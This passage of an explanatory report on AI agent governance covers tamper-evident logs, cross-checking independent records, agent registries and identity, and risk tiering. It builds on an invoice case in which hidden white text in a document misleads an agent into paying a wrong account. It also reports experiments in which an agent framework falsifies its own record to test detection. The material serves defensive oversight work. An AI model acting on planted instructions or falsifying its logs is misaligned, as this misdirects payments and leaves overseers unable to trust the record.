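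The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. If the chain no longer contains `e207` at entry 3, somebody has rewritten it. *aiAuthZ* notes that only this outside copy can reveal a complete rewrite by a privileged user. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator who controls it. This matters in the invoice case because the supplier may suspect the employee's company of changing its own log.

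A secret key makes rewriting the log harder. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), each hash depends on a key as well as on the entry, so nobody can calculate a valid hash without the key. The system detected all 500 test changes, which included edits, deletions and reordering. But anyone given the key to check the chain could also forge entries. Digital signatures avoid this problem by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. The supplier could then verify the company's log without being able to forge entries.

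A company can also use a hash chain and still delete sensitive text early. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself, so the company can erase an old prompt, keep its entry, and still verify the whole chain.

Another protection, called attestation, proves which software produced a record. Typically, a security chip takes a hash of a program as it loads and signs the result. An outsider can then compare this hash with that of the approved version. Attestation would expose a framework that an attacker had modified. It would not have helped with SWE-agent, which dropped tool calls while running exactly as released. It would also find nothing in the invoice case, because the white line changed what the model read, not the software.

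### A well-protected record can still be false

None of these methods proves that the framework recorded everything that happened, or that its entries were true when it wrote them. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding framework and then making the framework falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

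Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove a more general version of this point. An agent's log could be identical in two months, even if it covers every payment in the first month and the framework failed to record an extra payment in the second. No check that uses only the log can tell the two months apart, however well the company has protected the log.

In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues distinguish where a record comes from and how well it is protected. A record can be made directly by the software, inferred later by a person or model, or stated by the agent itself, which they consider the weakest source. It can be kept in an ordinary log, a tamper-evident log, in which changes leave signs, or an attested log. If the coordinating agent writes "I checked the account against the supplier's file" and the framework signs the entry, the signature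 protects the entry but is not evidence that the agent made the check.

In their survey of 71 works, they found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces. The descriptions of the tracing systems they compared do not establish either protection. The sample was curated, starting from fifteen works, and a system may have protections that its description omits. But Dai and colleagues reached a similar result when they used AI models to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. They found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes the log.

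Wang and colleagues consider attested traces an open problem. Signing a whole trace is resource-intensive and may expose private text. Protecting only its structure (which steps occurred and in what order) might be enough to reveal deletions without disclosing the contents.

### Comparing independent records

Dai and colleagues also tested how well a second record exposes a false one. For the second record, they kept a log outside the framework. A proxy recorded everything that passed between the framework and the model, and other software recorded which programs ran and which files changed. An automatic check then compared this log with the framework's record. Anything that appeared only in the outside log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the framework's record was an invention or a change.

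In a test with rules the team had fixed in advance, the check found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The outside log needed about as much space as the records it checked. The test covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may be worse for long tasks that involve several companies.

The two parts of the log catch different errors. In another experiment, the framework showed the model a false test result and also put it in the record, so the false result entered the proxy's log too. The other part of the log had recorded the test program's error code, which revealed the falsehood in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

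The employee's company could make the same kind of comparison. Suppose the coordinating agent's log contains a false entry, with a payment to the supplier's real account, ending 2290. The hash chain is intact because the entry was false from the start. The payment reference leads the investigator to the other records:

| Record | Who writes it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent's log | The agent's framework | 2290 |
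| Captured model traffic | A monitoring tool on the company's server | 2290 and 7731 in the input, 7731 in the reply |
| Gateway log | The company's gateway | 7731 |
| Transfer log | The payment company | 7731 |
| Supplier file | The company's accounts department | 2290 |

The three records in the middle all contradict the agent's log, and the framework wrote none of them. The investigator can conclude that the log entry is false and that the money went to the account ending 7731.

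The gateway's and the payment company's records match, but this doesn't show that 7731 was the right account, because both got the number from the coordinating agent. In the original invoice case, where the agent's log is accurate, only the supplier file would contradict the payment.

The company should also check for missing entries by searching the agent's log for every transfer on the payment company's full list for a month. If even one transfer has no entry, the log is incomplete. Finding an entry for every transfer supports the claim that the log is complete only if the payment company's list is itself complete.

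A missing log entry doesn't always mean that the agent acted without recording it. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record can't show which of these happened if it identifies only the account. An investigator can rule out use by a person only if each agent has an identity that nobody else uses.

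## How does an organisation know which agents it has?

An organisation can know which agents it has by keeping an agent registry and regularly comparing it with the agents it finds running. Most organisations can't yet do this reliably. In autumn 2025, only 21% kept a real-time inventory, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The comparison also requires every agent to have its own identity, because two agents that share an account look like one in the logs.

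### What a registry entry contains

In the invoice case, the payment company runs the payment agent, so its registry should have an entry for it. With invented values, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the payment agent | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `agent-7f3a` (name: payment-agent) | Connects the entry to spans and credentials |
| Owner | Head of payment operations | The person who answers for the agent |
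| Purpose | Pay approved invoices when a registered business customer asks | A stated goal to compare actions with |
| Model and version | `example-model-4-2026-10`, agent software 3.2 | Finding every agent with a known fault |
| Tools | `transfer`, `payment_status` | Spotting tools that the agent should not have |
| Permissions | Transfers of up to 25,000 euros, no changes to saved payees | Judging how much harm it could do |
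| Data reached | Payment instructions, account numbers, past transfers | Deciding whom to warn after a break-in |
| Parent agent | None in this company; customers' agents instruct it | Deciding which agents to stop together |
| State | Active since 3 March 2026, last seen today at 10:03 | Spotting abandoned agents |
| Risk tier | High | Deciding how closely to watch it |

A purpose is useful only if some actions fall outside it. If the owner had written "supports business customers", almost any payment would fit.

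The permissions in a registry entry can go out of date. If an engineer raises an agent's transfer limit in the payment system from 25,000 to 100,000 euros, an entry typed by hand will still show 25,000. The registry should therefore read permissions from the systems that enforce them. Staff still have to type in the owner and the purpose, because no other system is likely to hold them.

The employee's company needs its own entry for the payment agent, but it can't fill in most of the fields. It knows the agent's address, what the agent offers to do and whom to call at the payment company. It would have to ask about the model and the data, and might not get an answer.

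### Where to look for agents

A registry that relies on people to report their agents will miss the ones nobody reports. The security team therefore has to search for agents in several places, none of which will reveal all of them.

| Place | What a search can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Agents on the provider's own agent service | Agents inside ordinary programs, and accounts that the company doesn't know about |
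| Login systems | Service accounts, access keys, and outside apps that employees have allowed to act for them | Agents that use an employee's own login |
| Network traffic | Connections to model providers and MCP servers | Agents on other companies' servers |
| Employees' computers | Coding agents and the files that connect them to tools | Private devices |
| Code repositories | Agent frameworks, prompts and tool definitions | Agents that people build without code; whether the code is running |

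Combining the searches gives better results. For example, the login system might show that an unfamiliar program reads a shared mailbox every ten minutes. Searching the code repositories for the mailbox's name could then lead to the script and its author.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals about such discoveries in January 2026, in a survey that the identity company Token Security paid for. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by online business software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had made for themselves (40%).

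These figures show where organisations found agents, which depends partly on where they looked. They probably most often miss agents that use an employee's login from another company's servers. For example, an employee might let a personal assistant agent log in to the company's webmail with their password. The agent never runs on a company computer, its traffic doesn't cross the company's network, and the mail system records only the employee's name. If the employee had connected it through OAuth instead, the login system would at least have a record of the permission.

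Agents that a software supplier adds to an existing product are also easy to miss, because nobody in the company deployed them. Contracts and suppliers' update notices may be better places to look for them than any technical scan.

### Connecting an entry to a running agent

Any program can call itself "payment-agent", so the company needs to verify that a running program is the one registered under that name. Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that they send with each request. Anyone who copies the string can act as the agent, possibly for years if nobody changes it.

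Cryptographic keys are safer because the agent can prove that it has a secret without sending it. On Google Cloud, the process works roughly like this:

1. When a company deploys an agent, the platform gives it a unique identity that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software.
2. The platform also issues a certificate, a signed file that links this identity to a public key. The matching private key is the agent's secret.
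3. When the agent connects to a Google service, it uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own.
4. The service accepts the agent's access token only together with that proof, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it.
5. The certificate expires after 24 hours, and the platform renews it automatically.

A security team may need to identify an agent's software version, one running copy or the person the agent acts for, depending on the problem. If version 3.2 of a payment agent has a fault, the team needs to find every copy of that version. If one copy has saved a false account number in its memory, the team can isolate that copy and leave the others running. When an employee leaves the company, the team has to find every agent that still acts for that person.

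A certificate doesn't identify each run of an agent or establish the agent's authority to act for a person. Google's identity string contains the deployed agent's address but nothing specific to a single run, so telling two simultaneous tasks apart requires another identifier, such as a trace ID. NHIMG, a group that specialises in software identities, also warns against treating proof of which agent is acting as proof of what it may do for a person. That authority comes through the delegation chain. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, Google's logs show the identities of both the agent and the user.

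Many organisations haven't separated these identities. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which the identity company Aembit funded. Respondents could choose several answers. Only 36% gave agents their own identity, while 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity.

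### Identity standards in progress

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents prove who they are using existing standards for other running software, rather than new ones. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and is developing it as AIMS (Agent Identity Management System).

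SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* quotes the March version of the draft as calling static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". That version requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identity like Google's. The draft is intended as an informational document that proposes best practices, so no company has to follow it, although SecureW2, which sells certificate services, describes it as mandating cryptographic credentials.

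The draft also draws on the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets one organisation notify another of security events, such as a disabled account. In the invoice case, if the payment company suspected that the coordinating agent's credentials were stolen, it could automatically warn the employee's company, provided both had set up the framework.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, is still gathering opinions on how to identify AI agents. Booth and colleagues asked which metadata an agent's identity must include, whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") now summarises the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. According to Galluzzo, the centre plans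 a project to demonstrate agent identification, but organisations don't yet have a finished example to copy.

### From registration to retirement

A registry stays accurate only if each change to an agent also updates its record. The easiest time to create the record is when developers release the agent. AWS suggests having the software that packages and releases an agent also create its record and submit it for approval. The record then moves from draft to pending, and a reviewer approves or rejects it.

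The company should issue credentials only to agents with an approved registry entry. This gives teams a strong reason to register their agents and follows the six cyber agencies' advice to deny access to unregistered ones.

The company then compares the registry with the agents it observes, preferably every day for agents that can move money.

| Mismatch | Possible harmless cause | Possible serious cause |
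|---|---|---|
| A running agent has no entry | A team skipped registration | An attacker started the agent |
| An entry has no running agent | The agent runs once a month | Someone deleted the agent but left its permissions in place |
| The version differs | An update didn't reach the registry | Someone replaced the software |
| The agent uses an unlisted tool | Developers added a feature | Someone gave the agent more access than anybody approved |
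| One identity appears in two places | A second copy shares the work | A thief has the agent's credentials |

Someone has to investigate each mismatch, starting with the agent's owner if there is one. Stopping every unknown agent immediately would be risky, because one might be preparing the month's salaries. A reasonable rule is to suspend an unknown agent right away if it can make payments or delete data, and otherwise give the team that runs it a few days to explain.

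To suspend an agent, the company has to block its credentials as well as stop the program. If it stops only the program, a thief with a copy of the credentials can keep using them. If it only stops renewing the certificate, the agent may keep its access until the certificate expires, which on Google Cloud takes up to 24 hours. The company should also check for queued transfers and stop any sub-agents that can keep running without the agent.

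In Baron's survey, only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly cut off a misbehaving agent. To do so, 49% would disable the agent's identity, 49% would revoke its session tokens and 42% would shut down the environment it runs in. 7% had no clear way to revoke access.

Retiring agents is easy to neglect because an idle agent causes no visible trouble. Only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. On Google Cloud, an administrator has to remove a deleted agent's permissions by hand. Until then the permissions remain but are inactive, and a replacement agent can't inherit them, even if it has the same name and code, because it gets a new identity. The company therefore has to grant the replacement its permissions again, and should link the old and new registry entries.

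The company should keep an agent's registry entry, including earlier versions, after the agent is retired. An investigator who looks at a March payment in September needs to know who owned the agent in March and what it was allowed to do then.

### Sub-agents that exist for seconds

Suppose the coordinating agent starts a sub-agent to check the tax on each invoice, and the sub-agent runs for 40 seconds. If the company scans for running agents once an hour, it has a 40 in 3,600 chance, or about 1%, of seeing a given sub-agent. Scanning once a minute would raise the chance to about 67% but require sixty times as many scans.

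A more reliable method is for the software that starts sub-agents to report each start and stop. Each report should include the sub-agent's identifier, type and parent, and the trace ID of the task. If the sub-agent later appears in a disputed trace, an investigator can look up what it was, even months after it stopped.

A company that runs 200 tasks a day, each using 30 sub-agents, would start 6,000 sub-agents a day, too many for people to approve individually. The company can instead approve each type of sub-agent once, with a list of allowed tools, a maximum lifetime and a limit on how many may run at the same time. Each sub-agent of that type then gets its own identifier, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and a credential that expires within minutes and gives it no more permissions than its parent has.

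*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, covers platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement about an agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The server that issues the token establishes trust in the platform once, using the platform's published keys. A new agent may not reuse an old agent's identifier, which prevents it from inheriting the old agent's permissions or history.

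Some sub-agents will still be missing from the registry. If the coordinating agent writes a script that calls a model directly, the script may work as a sub-agent without the framework reporting that one has started. The script would probably use the coordinating agent's credentials, so its actions would appear under that agent's identity. Operating-system monitoring could detect the script, at least on the organisation's own computers.

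### How good are the survey figures?

*Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey of IT and security professionals that received 285 responses in September and October 2025. It found that 21% of organisations had a real-time inventory of their agents, 32% kept records that weren't in real time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. If some of those plans succeeded, the share with a real-time inventory is higher now.

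The figure that Surapani and colleagues cite, that 28% of organisations can trace actions to a human sponsor, comes from the same survey. But the Cloud Security Alliance describes these organisations as able to trace actions "to a human or system" across all environments. A further 46% could trace actions in some environments. The 28% might include organisations that could trace a payment only to a scheduling program, so the share that can always find a person could be lower.

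The wording of the question affects the result. In Baron's survey, which didn't ask about all environments, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% strongly agreed, which is close to the 28%.

Companies that sell identity products paid for all three surveys and helped write the questionnaires: Strata for the one on inventories, Aembit for Baron's and Token Security for the one on unknown agents. Cloud Security Alliance staff analysed the answers. The sponsors benefit if the results look alarming, and some summaries are more alarming than the answers behind them. The Alliance's headline was that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, although respondents had reported agents they had already discovered. In Baron's summary, 68% of respondents could not "clearly distinguish" agents' actions from people's, but that figure includes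 those who could do so, just not *very* clearly.

The surveys are still reasonable evidence that many organisations have incomplete inventories, because respondents had little reason to make their employers look bad. The exact percentages are less reliable. In the Token Security survey, 68% said they were highly confident in their view of their agents, so many of those who had just discovered an unknown agent must have been confident too.

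### The registries of Microsoft, Google and AWS

The three large cloud companies all offer agent registries, but each finds agents automatically only in certain places.

| | Microsoft Agent 365 | Google Agent Registry | AWS Agent Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds or imports | Agents with a Microsoft identity; imports from four outside platforms in preview | Supported agents in the project that hosts the registry | Agents on AWS's AgentCore service, in all of an organisation's accounts |
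| Needs manual entry | Other agents that the company wants to list | Agents in other projects, on the company's own servers or in other clouds | Agents outside AgentCore |
| Effect on a running agent | Administrators can limit its access | A gateway consults the registry before passing on requests | Approval decides whether others can find it |

No registry can guarantee that it lists every agent in an organisation, because an agent that uses an employee's password from outside may look exactly like the employee. Microsoft nevertheless promises "a complete view of all agents", including what it calls shadow agents.

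Microsoft's import feature covers agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. For now, an administrator has to start each import manually, although Microsoft plans scheduled imports. An agent deployed on Amazon after the last import will be missing until the next one.

On Google Cloud, a company can use one project for its central registry, but automatic registration covers only the agents in that project. An employee who deploys an agent in another project has to add it to the central registry by hand. Mistakes in manual entries can also weaken security. Google Cloud warns that if someone registers an ordinary web service as an agent, the policies for web services won't apply to it as expected.

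AWS announced on 31 August 2026 that its registry was generally available in five regions. Its automatic detection covers more of an organisation than Google's because it works across all accounts. AWS writes that this "avoids shadow agents", but that is true only of agents on AgentCore. The registry can also list agents that run elsewhere, including in other clouds, if somebody enters them.

An agent can also remain in place after someone rejects or deletes its registry entry. AWS describes approval as control over what people can discover, so an agent can keep running after a reviewer rejects its record, unless someone also blocks its credentials. On Google Cloud, deleting a manual entry does not delete the agent.

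These products have changed quickly. Microsoft announced that Agent 365 would replace an earlier registry interface from May 2026, and its *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* told customers using the earlier interface to plan to register their agents again. AWS required customers of its preview version to move their records to a new format. A company should therefore export its entries regularly and keep its own copy, especially of fields such as owner and purpose that no scan could restore.

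### One registry, linked registries or public ones?

A company that uses all three clouds may have three registries that don't share entries, plus others of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 60% of respondents to the Strata survey kept a registry in a custom or standalone database, 42% in their login system and 34% in an internal service registry, which means many must have had more than one.

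**One central registry** lets a security team answer urgent questions with a single search. If a model version turns out to have a dangerous fault, the team can find every agent that uses it and who owns each one. The team can also check the agents it observes against one list instead of several.

The central list depends on imports, though, and these can be late or create two entries for the same agent. The keys used for imports are also a valuable target, because a thief could use them to damage agents on several platforms at once. Microsoft requires an Amazon key that can run and delete agents as well as list them, and its Databricks connection needs administrator access. Teams may also avoid the registry if approval takes weeks.

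**Linked registries** remain separate but describe agents in a common format. Without a common format, every pair of registries needs its own connector, according to an AWS post in HKU SPACE's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*. Connecting *n* registries this way takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connectors, so five registries need ten, whereas a common format requires only one per registry.

Agentic Resource Discovery, announced in June 2026, is a specification for this purpose. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes existing registries as "fragmented and siloed". Microsoft lists Cisco, GitHub and Nvidia among the partners, and AWS contributed feedback.

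The specification helps agents and developers find useful services, which requires less information than security does. An example entry from AGNTCY (2026) lists an identifier, name, type, address, capabilities and some typical requests, but no owner, permissions or risk tier. The search interface is also read-only, so a security team couldn't use it to suspend an agent. A company could link its registries this way to find agents, but it would still need a fuller internal record for each one.

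**Public registries** would help when agents from different companies interact. Under the same specification, a company can publish a catalogue of its agents on its own web domain. Before accepting an instruction, the payment company could check that the coordinating agent is listed in the catalogue of the employee's company.

Attackers can also use a public list to learn which agents exist, where to reach them and what they can do. Companies would probably leave out their internal agents for this reason, so a missing entry wouldn't prove that an agent was fake. Publishers also write the descriptions themselves, and may exaggerate or let them go out of date.

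The specification allows publishers to sign their entries, but a signature may not prove that an entry is genuine. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* advises checking whether anyone who could alter the catalogue could also alter the key that verifies it. If so, an attacker who takes over the company's website can add a false agent and sign its entry with a new key. For payments, companies are safer if they exchange keys when they sign their contract and use the public catalogue only to find each other's agents.

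## How is an agent's risk tier set, and what should change with it?

An organisation sets an agent's risk tier by scoring how much harm the agent could do and how easily something could go wrong, then using a rule to convert the scores into a tier such as low, medium or high. It should use the tier to set how much text it keeps, how sensitive its alerts are and how quickly someone responds. Published schemes score similar things but combine the scores so differently that the same payment agent can be in the top tier of one scheme and the bottom tier of another. No published study seems to have tested whether tiers predict incidents.

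Risk tiers are useful mainly because a company with 300 agents can't debate how to monitor each one separately. AIGI (2025), a governance research group at Oxford, describes tiers as definite thresholds that trigger stronger precautions. It was writing about the most advanced AI systems, but such a company needs definite thresholds too.

### What a tier measures

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood. Severity depends on the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can make changes or only read, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent chooses its steps, how complex the task is, and whether the agent reads content from untrusted sources. The framework also treats an agent from an outside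 supplier as riskier, because the organisation sees less of how it works.

An action can be harder to reverse than it looks. A database entry is easy to correct, but IMDA points out that the original change may already have triggered an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

The number of people an agent affects matters too. It is one of twelve factors in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme from the Responsible AI Institute, an industry body. The scale for this factor runs from a single user to a whole enterprise or the public. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier.

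Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a formula designed for banks:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the severity of the worst harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is its autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is the total of the points given to each of the agent's tools, with 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data and 5 for one that does something irreversible, up to a maximum of 20. An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in the top tier, and one that scores below 15.2 is in the bottom tier.

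The paper *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. The levels do not take harm into account, so an agent whose only tool is a calculator still counts as highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

### One payment agent, four answers

The payment agent in the invoice case has two tools, one that sends transfers and one that checks their status. Suppose it gets the maximum impact score of 10.

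| Scheme | Nobody approves transfers | Someone approves every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | No numbered tier; severe and hard to reverse, so a person should approve payments | Still severe, but less likely to go wrong |
| Liu and colleagues | Tier 3, the highest | Tier 3, the highest |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Tier 1, the highest (score 32.2) | Tier 3, the lowest (score 8.2) |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 5, the highest | Probably level 4 |

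The largest disagreement is about human approval. In the formula, approval cuts autonomy from 5 to 1, which removes four fifths of the impact term. That reduction is far too large if the approver is an employee who clicks "yes" 200 times a day. IMDA warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right.

The autonomy scale has a different weakness here, because it defines the user as whoever makes the request, even if that is another agent. The payment agent would therefore count as less autonomous if it asked the coordinating agent to confirm each transfer, even though the white text has already misled the coordinating agent.

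Tier numbers are also easy to misread, since "Tier 3" is the highest tier in one scheme and the lowest in another. Companies that compare agents should exchange the scores for each factor.

Two people using the same scheme can score the same agent differently. Liu and colleagues give an illustrative agent for purchases and payments a 1 for authority and a 1 for reversibility, which their own rubric defines as "read-only or advisory" and "fully reversible". This agent ends up in the middle tier, although full authority to execute transactions should score 3. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

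### Grading the three agents in the invoice case

The rule below borrows the idea that one severe factor is enough, but applies it only to factors that measure harm:

1. An agent is **high** if it scores 3 for data and tools, power to change things, reversibility or people affected.
2. Otherwise it is **medium** if any factor scores 2 or 3, and **low** if every factor scores 1.
3. An agent that can instruct a higher-tier agent, without a person's approval, takes that agent's tier.

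| Factor | Meaning of a 3 | Coordinating agent | Supplier's agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and tools | Passwords, health records or similar | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power to change things | Moves money or changes access rights | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can reliably undo the action | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| People affected | The whole company or the public | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independence from approval | Nobody approves individual actions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
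| Untrusted content | Reads documents that outsiders may have written | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Tier from its own scores | | Medium | Medium | High |
| Final tier | | High | Medium | High |

If the company rounded the averages instead, all three agents would be medium. The payment agent scores low for untrusted content because an account-number field can't carry a hidden instruction. In an average, that low score would partly offset the risk that the agent sends money that can't be recovered. Liu and colleagues give a similar example of a decision-support system that averages 1.42 and would look low-risk, except that it handles regulated data.

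However, letting one factor decide can put most agents in the top tier. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the highest tier and none is in the lowest. Even a tool that only suggests code is rated medium. They argue that strictness encourages better design, but a security team learns little about priorities from a list on which most agents are high-risk. That is why autonomy and untrusted content can't make an agent high-risk by themselves in the rule above. An agent that summarises public web pages for one person may read many hidden instructions, but it has little power to act on them.

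Another option is to keep the factors separate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a tier for autonomy alone, from T0 to T4, with reversibility, data access and four other factors recorded next to it. An unassessed agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled", and the institution then has to assess it, suspend its work or document that it accepts the risk. This is a sensible default for agents found in a search of the network.

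### Tiers inherited through delegation

The coordinating agent can't send money, and its own scores put it in the medium tier. But it can tell the payment agent to send money, and the payment agent will obey, so anyone who can mislead the coordinating agent can use the payment agent's powers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself.

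An agent should inherit the highest risk tier among the agents it can instruct, whether directly or through other agents. A scheduling assistant that scores 1 on every factor still belongs in the high tier if it can instruct the coordinating agent to pay invoices.

Liu and colleagues go further and give every agent in a multi-agent system the highest tier found in it. That rule would make the supplier's agent high-tier too, because its invoice led to the payment. But almost everything in a company eventually influences a payment. It is more practical to leave the supplier's agent at medium, since it can't order a payment, and have the coordinating agent treat everything the supplier's agent sends as untrusted.

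A company can also remove the reason for the higher tier. If the payment system rejected any account missing from the supplier file, the coordinating agent could no longer send money to a new account, and the medium tier might be enough. Human approval can have the same effect if the request shows the approver both account numbers. A request that shows only "Pay invoice INV-2041, 18,400 euros?" would not have stopped the false payment.

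### Should a tier change?

A fixed tier is easy to audit. If an investigator asks why nobody reviewed a payment, the company can show the agent's tier, the scores behind it and who approved them. An attacker also can't lower a fixed tier by making an agent behave well for a few months.

An agent can change after its risk tier is set. Someone may raise a payment agent's transfer limit or connect a new tool, or the supplier may replace the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a snapshot, and advise repeating the assessment when an agent's abilities, tools or setting change. IMDA suggests matching the review to the change, with a light check for a reworded prompt and a full review for a new model or more autonomy.

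Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter about new models. They would suspend the agent immediately and reinstate it only after it passes its tests again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. If the agent handles payments, suppliers could go unpaid because a model provider released an update. Where the provider allows it, the company should stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally. These scores allow a quick response, but a good record doesn't reduce the damage a payment agent could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle this well by separating an agent's tier, which reflects its design, from a status such as "validated", "under review" or "quarantined", which can change at any time.

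It is probably best to change an agent's risk tier only after a recorded event, such as a new tool, permission or model, and to change its status in response to its behaviour. Software can tighten the status automatically, but a person should decide when to relax it.

### What the tier should decide

No published scheme sets all of the values below, so they are only a reasonable starting point. The company would keep trace spans without text for every tier.

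| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | Prompts and replies, for a week | Prompts, replies and tool results, for six months | Everything the model read, with the original files, for as long as the accounts department keeps its copies |
| Alert threshold | A clear breach, such as use of an unlisted tool | Also unusual patterns, such as three times the normal number of messages | Also any mismatch with the request or with company records |
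| Reviewer | The agent's owner | A security analyst | A security analyst and someone who knows the task, such as an accountant |
| Deadline | Two weeks | One working day | Before an irreversible action goes ahead; otherwise one hour |
| First response | A note in the agent's record | Reduced permissions, such as read-only access | A pause |
| Response to a confirmed problem | Reduced permissions | Suspension | Suspension, including any sub-agents |

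In the invoice case, whether the company keeps its money depends on whether the coordinating agent inherits the high tier. If it does, its instruction to pay an account that isn't in the supplier file triggers an alert, and the payment waits while an accountant compares the numbers. If the agent is in the medium tier, the instruction might not trigger an alert. Even if it did, an analyst would look at it within a working day, while the transfer goes out within a minute.

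The response to an alert should depend on its severity as well as the agent's tier. IMDA suggests a scheduled review for minor alerts, a halt for serious ones, and termination with a fallback if an agent fails catastrophically. An agent whose credentials appear in two places at once needs immediate suspension, even if its tier is low.

Narayanan and Nagaraj are among the few who give numbers for each risk tier. Their monitor measures how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from tested examples. A moderate change leads to human review within 2 days in the top tier, 5 in the middle and 14 in the bottom. A large change, or a missed deadline, leads to quarantine. Two days is much too slow for payments, which would need to be paused before the review. They also accept false alarms in 5% of normal monitoring periods for the top tier, 1% for the middle and 10% for the bottom, so the least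 dangerous agents would waste the most reviewer attention per check.

False alarms limit how often a company can use pauses. If it makes 200 payments a day and wrongly stops 5% of them, someone has to clear ten by hand. That is manageable, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take. These records can reveal when a reviewer is providing little oversight, for example by approving every request in three seconds.

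Suspending one agent can also stop others. In the system that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, a failed agent blocks every agent that relies on its output, directly or indirectly. If the supplier's agent failed its tests, the coordinating agent would stop, and so would payments to every other supplier, even though refusing documents from that one supplier would be enough.

A company can reduce these costs by grading tasks as well as agents. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, with audits every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The payment agent could similarly check the status of a transfer without a pause. Limits based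 on the amount need more care, because a thief can split 18,400 euros into forty small payments.

### Do tiers predict incidents?

The published schemes offer no evidence on this. Liu and colleagues scored typical agents, not real ones with known histories. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents. One failure blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, but that result follows from their blocking rule. Dayos reports saving 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates for its tiers.

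Testing whether risk tiers predict incidents would be difficult because an agent's tier affects how many incidents occur and how many are detected. Closer monitoring detects more incidents among high-tier agents, while pauses and approvals prevent some. A tiering scheme could therefore work well and still show no difference in recorded incidents between tiers. Researchers would need to count prevented incidents too, and compare agents with similar controls.

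Consistency is much easier to test. A company can ask two teams to grade the same twenty agents separately and see how often they agree. If one team calls a payment agent's actions "fully reversible" and the other doesn't, the company should fix the definitions before it relies on the tiers.

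## How can software tell that an agent's actions do not fit its goal?

Software can apply rules to sequences of actions, measure how far an agent departs from its usual behaviour, ask a second AI model to judge each step, or track which inputs led to an action. Input tracking suits the invoice case best because it can stop a payment whose account number came from an outside document, even if nobody knows the number is false. The other methods would probably miss the false payment unless they also had a record of the supplier's accounts.

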